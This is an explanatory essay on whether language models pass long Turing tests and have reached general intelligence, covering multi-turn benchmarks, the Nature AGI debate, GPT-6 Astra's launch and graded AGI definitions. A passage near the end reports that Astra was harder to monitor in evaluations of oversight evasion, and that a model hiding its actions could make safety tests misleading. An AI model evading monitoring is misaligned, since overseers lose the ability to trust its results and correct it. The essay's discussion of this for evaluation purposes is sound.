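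As of December 2026, no published test appears to have had expert interrogators question a leading model for an hour or more. Some of the Finnish games lasted that long, but their interrogators were not AI experts. The Kurzweil–Kapor bet therefore still seems to be open. Without such a test, evidence on sustained conversation has to come from experiments that measure parts of it.

### Losing the thread

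In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first released in 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took tasks that models could do well and spread the instructions over several messages. In one arithmetic problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs. The repairs raise the house's value by 150%, to $200,000, so his profit is $70,000. In the split version, the user first asks about Josh's profit, then gives the price, the repair cost and the increase in value one at a time.

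The team ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, using another LLM to play the user. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were split across several messages. GPT-4.1's score on the arithmetic problems fell from 91.7% to 70.7%. When it got the same pieces as a list in a single message, it scored 89.7%, so the new wording was not the main problem.

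Most of the loss came from inconsistency. When a model tried the same split task ten times, its good and bad runs typically differed by about 50 points. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then kept to it after the user supplied the real details. Restating all the information and asking them to try again helped, but didn't fully restore their performance.

Two messages were enough to cause the drop, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause. An interrogator could exploit this weakness in five minutes. Memory in the ordinary sense wasn't the problem either, because the model could reread everything the user had written. A model could also reread a two-hour interview. Someone typing 40 words a minute without a break would produce 4,800 words, and by 2024 some models could take in hundreds of times as much. The difficulty is using the earlier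 messages correctly. People also jump to conclusions, and the experiment had no human comparison to show whether they would have done much better.

Newer models still have the problem to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the experiment, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

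Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, made the conversations more realistic by having the user change what they ask for. Someone might ask for a restaurant in New York, add that they are vegan, switch to Brooklyn and then ask to book a table. Each conversation had six such changes and ended with a request whose correct answer the researchers knew, so they could mark it automatically. The table compares scores on the original tasks with scores after these changes.

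| Task | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 99.0% → 80.5% | 98.0% → 82.0% |
| Database queries | 80.0% → 71.0% | 75.0% → 72.0% |
| Research by searching documents | 65.0% → 57.0% | 51.0% → 40.0% |
| Repairing software | 86.0% → 80.0% | 86.0% → 84.0% |

GPT 5.5 went from 2 wrong answers to 39 on the 200 arithmetic problems. Its score fell much less on software repair, which is far harder, perhaps because an agent can look at the code again and run it. A few other models scored zero on software repair after the changes. At least one of them, GPT 5.1, repeatedly ran out of allowed actions, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean the model misunderstood the user.

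Training can remove much of the weakness. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models learned to recover 75% to 100% of the performance they had lost when arithmetic problems were given in pieces, and then needed little extra training to improve on other kinds of task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that models which look up documents usually do worse when a question arrives in pieces, but at least one kept nearly all of its performance. A test designed around this weakness therefore can't be relied on to keep exposing machines until 2029.

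Models also score lower on follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, though some follow-ups may have been harder. In *ToolTurns* (2026), where agents use software tools during a conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the first request to about 65% on the next, then rose to 68.6%. Part of this modest drop may be a marking error, because the program that judged the answers had no access to evidence the model had gathered earlier.

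A conversation that lasts weeks or months becomes too long for a model to reread, so the software around the model has to summarise old messages or search through them. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether personal assistants could still use evidence from earlier in a long history, including after the software had compressed it. The leading models were fairly stable, but several smaller open models got much worse and sometimes treated a question as answerable without finding the evidence they needed. As with the ARC games, the scores depend on the software as well as the model.

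### Judges who know the person

Choosing judges who have known the real person for years can make a short conversation more demanding. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) call this the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with someone they know and with an impersonator, then must say which is which. When all the players were people, interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds, hardly better than guessing.

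The researchers then built a system to imitate the lead author, a 29-year-old man. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and could search an archive of about 434,000 messages from ten years of his conversations. It also had his personality scores, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The interrogators were 20 of his friends and colleagues, who had known him for 2 to 13 years and were not told that an AI was playing.

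In ten rounds, the system competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and interrogators picked the system seven times. In another twenty rounds, it competed with the author himself, and interrogators picked him thirteen times. Both results are compatible with guessing. With so few rounds, the true rate at which friends could recognise the author might be anywhere from 43% to 82%. He was also answering two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

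The friends' comments give more detail about what the system got wrong. It overused his emojis and opened three messages with "Yo bruh". When one friend called it incompetent, it didn't push back as the author would have. The author mentioned New Orleans, where he and a friend had been to a bachelor party, and the system received the remark but didn't follow up on it. Still, only 6 of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected an AI.

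Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. This rule kept them from asking questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would have exposed the system at once. In a long conversation without this rule, friends would probably detect most impersonators, human or machine.

In the mixed group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, nobody knew how many of the three others in their room were human. After three minutes, everyone, including the LLMs, had to name the humans. The people's answers were 72% accurate and the LLMs' were 47% accurate. The LLMs sent more messages than the people did, and their messages were more than three times as long. All four models were small, so the result shows little about the leading ones. The platform lets people return repeatedly, which could make a much longer test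 possible, but its conversations so far have been shorter than Jones and Bergen's.

### Why companion chatbots don't count

Some people talk to a companion chatbot every day for months, far longer than any judge would under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules. But they know it is a program and usually have no reason to try to expose it. Someone who wants a pleasant evening will change the subject after a strange reply that an interrogator would pursue. People who find the chatbot repetitive or forgetful are also likely to stop using it, so those who remain after six months are not a fair sample of judges.

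These conversations show that a machine can hold some people's interest for a long time. To turn them into a Turing test, researchers could recruit pen pals, tell them that half their correspondents are machines, and ask them after three months which ones are. The researchers would also need human witnesses willing to write to strangers for that long. The models would probably be out of date by the time the results came in.

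### More intelligence or more biography?

Robert French thought a machine's lack of lived experience would always give it away, and a two-hour conversation leaves plenty of time to ask a witness about childhood, family and work. A person can answer from memory, while a machine has to invent a life and keep its details consistent, which takes planning and a good grasp of how people live. Those are real abilities, but an equally capable machine would fail early if it told the truth about itself.

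Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters who used an adversarial Turing test to define AGI, conceded that judges might still identify an AI long after it had become highly capable and economically valuable. This seems likely. Models can already finish software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, so they can evidently keep track of a long piece of work. But an expert might still recognise a model by its style or a gap in its life story, in which case failing a two-hour test would show only that it wasn't human.

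Passing a much longer test would be much stronger evidence than passing a five-minute one, provided the judges used the time well. They could teach the witness the rules of an invented game in the first hour, play it in the second, and then change a rule and ask how the strategy should change. Childhood memories wouldn't help the witness, who couldn't have prepared for that particular game. But a machine that learned the game much faster than people do would have to hide it, because the judges would still be looking for a human.

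Judges could avoid this by no longer asking the witness to pretend to be human and scoring how well it learns instead. An invented game has a winner, so anyone could score it. But judges would have to rely on their own opinions to decide whether the witness had said anything original about the game or led the conversation in a worthwhile direction, and a second panel might disagree.

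## Do experts agree that machines have reached human-level intelligence?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues concluded in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026) that current LLMs already have general intelligence. They judged LLMs the way we judge other people. Because any single test leaves room for doubt, we talk to people, watch them solve problems and form an opinion over time. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen is a linguist (not the Bergen who ran Turing tests with Jones).

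### The case in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues start with a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego explains that they look for breadth (ability in areas as different as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They don't require perfection or mastery of every task, since no person has either. They also don't require a machine to work like a brain or surpass humans.

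The main step is an inference from behaviour. We never look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, so Chen and colleagues think it unfair to demand this of machines. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that there is no "bright line" test, although clear cases exist. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

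1. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The expert level requires gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judged that the leading LLMs had reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third because hardly any human reaches it. AI systems have since solved several famous mathematical problems, which is at least some evidence for the third tier. However, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model, not GPT-6 Astra. One model proving theorems and another running errands doesn't show that either can do both.

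Chen and colleagues also answer ten objections. One is that LLMs have no body. They reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only through radio messages, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. Another is that LLMs don't set their own goals. They reply that the Oracle of Delphi would still be intelligent if it gave accurate answers but spoke only when asked.

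The second reply is weaker than the first. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, suggested that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations. People do this all the time, and it seems to be a cognitive task, so it ought to count under the article's opening definition. The oracle might therefore be intelligent without being generally intelligent.

A third objection is that LLMs need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays as well as one who took one year. But François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning, so he would call the faster learner more intelligent. The two sides can agree on every fact about the players and still disagree about which is more intelligent, because they define intelligence differently.

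### What the critics dispute

Philosophers disagreed sharply in the 51 comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). The first commenter said LLMs had reached that level more than two years earlier, and the second said "No, of course not."

Vannacci's letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), objected that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces thought, and we have no rival explanation for what intelligent people do. But engineers built LLMs and know their operating principle, which is to predict the next piece of text. Vannacci considers this enough to explain their behaviour without reference to understanding. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that a system does things its known mechanism cannot fully explain.

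But "it predicts text" describes what a model learned to do and doesn't explain how it solves an unpublished physics problem. Vannacci's standard also looks impossible to meet, because everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. The same is presumably true of a brain, and it would be odd if people stopped being intelligent once neuroscientists had explained how their brains work. Vannacci could reply that people would still count as intelligent because we get the concept of intelligence from them. But then a machine's intelligence would depend on how closely it resembles us, not on whether we know how it works.

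The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better argument for treating the two cases differently, in a comment on Daily Nous. In a grocery shop, a glance is enough to tell that something is fruit, unless you know that many people have spent years making convincing imitations. Similarly, knowing where an answer came from should affect what we infer from it.

Suppose, for example, that you think a witness is equally likely to be intelligent or not, and that an intelligent witness would certainly answer well. If an unintelligent person would answer this well only 1% of the time, good answers raise the probability of intelligence from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.01), or 99%. If an unintelligent machine trained on a vast amount of human writing would answer this well half the time, good answers raise it only to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%. You can therefore reasonably draw a weaker conclusion about the machine than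 about the person from the same conversation. The difference shrinks when the questions are new and difficult, because imitation is then less likely to produce the right answer.

Maudlin goes further. Like Block, he uses the lookup table to argue that no output could be enough by itself to show intelligence. He adds that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can produce good outputs without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

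The philosopher Edward Feser has an objection that would apply to any computer, however well it performed. In a 2013 paper, "Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought", he defended an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. When you add two numbers, you are following the rule for addition and no other rule.
2. Nothing physical settles which rule a machine is following. Every sum a calculator has ever done fits addition, but also fits a rule that agrees with addition up to some enormous number and gives 5 for everything beyond it.
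3. So thinking of this kind is not a purely physical process, and a purely physical machine cannot do it.

One can reply that the calculator's circuits show what it would do with larger numbers. Feser's side answers that a real calculator would eventually break down, and that only its designer's intentions make one result correct and another a malfunction. The first premise is also open to doubt, because Saul Kripke, who devised the example of the strange rule, used it to ask what makes it true that a *person* means addition. Feser accepts that human thought is partly immaterial, and anyone who doesn't will probably suspect that one of the premises is false. If Feser is right, the evidence in the three tiers bears only on what machines can do, not on whether they think.

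Other critics object to the wording. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term people adopted for something beyond ordinary AI and often use to mean superintelligence. Their article distinguishes general intelligence from superintelligence, but "AGI" still brings to mind C-3PO, the talking robot in *Star Wars*. The post also describes human-level intelligence as a set of intertwined abilities, so a machine might have it in one sense and lack it in another.

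Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but accuse critics of a bias towards humans when the critics mention tasks that involve moving a body. Chen and colleagues could fix this by limiting the definition to mental tasks, but they would have to explain how to separate those from physical ones.

Demis Hassabis objects that today's systems can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make elementary mistakes. He thinks a general intelligence should not be so uneven. But people are uneven too. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compared the weaknesses of LLMs to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and pointed out that patients don't lose their general intelligence as a result.

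Still, machines' uneven abilities make it harder to infer intelligence from their behaviour. As the Winograd challenge showed, success at one task is weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person. A philosophy professor can also roughly predict which questions they will get wrong. If a machine's failures are harder to predict, we can learn less from its successes about how it would do on untried tasks, so Chen and colleagues need more evidence for a machine than they would for a person.

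### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Seven months after the *Nature* article, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He suggested that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Within days Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI uses, wrote that "AGI has arrived."

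AGI Society points out that neither of them said what they meant by AGI or which test had convinced them. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He also said the term no longer triggered any contract provisions, as it had under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Judging by the Remote Labor Index, Astra doesn't meet this definition, because it succeeded on only about a fifth of the freelance projects. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the definition itself. She asks in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) why economic value should decide what counts as general intelligence, since wages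 and regulation affect which work is valuable.

Astra impressed outside evaluators, but they did not endorse the claim. It had nearly mastered ARC Prize's games, but ARC Prize had said when it launched them that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that independent researchers attributed the record scores to heavy optimisation of prompts. That explanation doesn't fit the ARC result very well, since Astra's near-perfect score depended on software that preserved the model's own reasoning.

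OpenAI's other figures show the unevenness that Hassabis complains about. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 (2026) describes in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* as closer to real office work. 吴 concludes that Astra can match or beat people when the rules are clear and the answers can be checked, but still often fails when a task is long and its goal is vague.

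### Grades instead of a pass mark

If a yes-or-no verdict depends so much on where one draws the line, it may be better to draw several. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which grades a system's performance separately from its breadth. A general system reaches a given level if it performs that well on most of a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills.

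| Level | Standard of performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | Better than about 90% of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | Better than about 99% of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at level 1 as a general system and AlphaFold at level 5 as a narrow one. Under their scheme, a program can be superhuman without being general. But the scheme didn't include a list of tasks, so two people could agree on the levels and still place the same model differently. Wu (吴) reports that DeepMind now also divides AGI into ten cognitive dimensions for testing.

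In *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They chose ten abilities to test using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research into which human test scores rise and fall together. Testers adapt tasks that psychologists give to people and award up to 10 points for each ability, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

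| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The separate scores are more useful than the total, in which a high score in one area makes up for a low score in another. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both models zero. A total of 57 also does not mean "57% of the way to AGI", because the last points may be much harder to gain than the first.

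Both the list of abilities and their equal weights are choices. A well-educated adult who is deaf would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but nobody would say they lack general intelligence. Chen and colleagues made a similar point using Hawking as an example. The theory also describes which abilities go together in people, and abilities may be grouped quite differently in a machine.

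On their project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. To score those two models, someone would have to decide whether software that saves notes between conversations counts as part of a model's memory. ARC Prize faced a similar question with its games, and the choice greatly affected Astra's score.

### Useful and safe instead of humanlike

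In the same month that Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition, a meeting at the Royal Society in London marked 75 years since Turing's paper. More than 175 people attended and over 1,000 watched online (University of Southampton, *Web Science Institute celebrates 75 years of the Turing Test*, 2025). Many of the speakers thought human likeness was the wrong thing to test. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they wanted to retire the test because people are too easily fooled. The host, Wendy Hall, said Turing had "overestimated the intelligence of human beings".

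The philosopher Shannon Vallor dismissed AGI as a meaningless concept too, according to The New World's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* Not all the speakers can have agreed, since two of them, Gary Marcus and Yarin Gal, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

Jones and Bergen's interrogators, who knew that one of their witnesses was a machine, were usually right about ELIZA, so it isn't quite right that people are too easily fooled for the test to mean anything. The speakers also worried about lawyers filing briefs that contain material a chatbot made up, and about teenagers whom chatbots had encouraged to kill themselves. We would learn little about either danger from a higher or lower win rate. The musician Peter Gabriel asked how governments could set up international safety rules, and the discussion turned to civil aviation, where about 190 countries have agreed on common standards.

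On this view, we should ask whether a system does useful work and whether it is safe, not whether it resembles us. OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how such a test can work without first settling whether a system is AGI. A model reaches the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI delayed Astra for more safety testing when the model seemed likely to reach this threshold, then gave only a small group of trusted testers access to its strongest hacking abilities.

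But safety tests share the difficulties of other tests. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. If a model can hide what it is doing, a good result on a safety test may be as misleading as a convincing conversation. Some safety questions are also directly about how well a program can imitate a person, such as whether it can pose as a relative on the telephone.

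### Have the goalposts moved?

People who think machines have reached human-level intelligence often complain that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Hendrycks and colleagues, who don't think machines have reached that level yet, also call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost". The complaint covers two things, only one of which is a change of standard.

After OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC Prize's original puzzles, the foundation released harder ones of the same type, saying that as AI advances, "our benchmarks must advance with them." This is honest, because the foundation uses the tests to find what machines can't yet do and never promised that a pass would prove AGI. It would be unfair only if someone had agreed beforehand that solving the first set would prove AGI and then required machines to solve the second.

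The Turing test turned out not to measure what people thought it did. Its value as evidence depends on interrogators being hard to fool. At the Royal Society, the philosopher Peter Millican said ELIZA had shown that people were much easier to deceive than anyone expected, which somewhat undermined the test. Weizenbaum published ELIZA in 1966, almost sixty years before GPT-4.5 passed, so critics did not invent this problem to dismiss a machine's success. The experiments with LLMs added to the evidence, since few interrogators asked anything that required knowledge or reasoning.

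A useful way to check an objection is to ask whether it would still have been reasonable if the machine had failed. Maudlin's objection passes this check because Block's lookup table dates from 1981, when no program could hold a decent conversation. Someone who accepted olympiad medals as proof of general intelligence until a model won one, and only then asked for a new theory of physics, would fail it. Hassabis does ask for a new theory of physics, but he does so because his definition of AGI covers everything that human brains have achieved.

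The standard for AGI can also be lowered. OpenAI's charter set a demanding standard in 2018, and in September 2026 the company's president announced the AGI era while describing AGI as a spiritual concept. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called the term "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reports. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes AGI as a technical term whose meaning "has slipped". Well before Astra, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had claimed that the LLMs of its day were already general, much as ENIAC was a general-purpose computer in 1945 despite being slow and unreliable.

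One remedy is to write the standard down before any system meets it. At the end of 2024, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten very different tasks and specified that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), published the day Astra came out, reported that no AI had succeeded at any of them as far as Marcus knew. If one system eventually does eight, he will find it hard to ask for a different standard.
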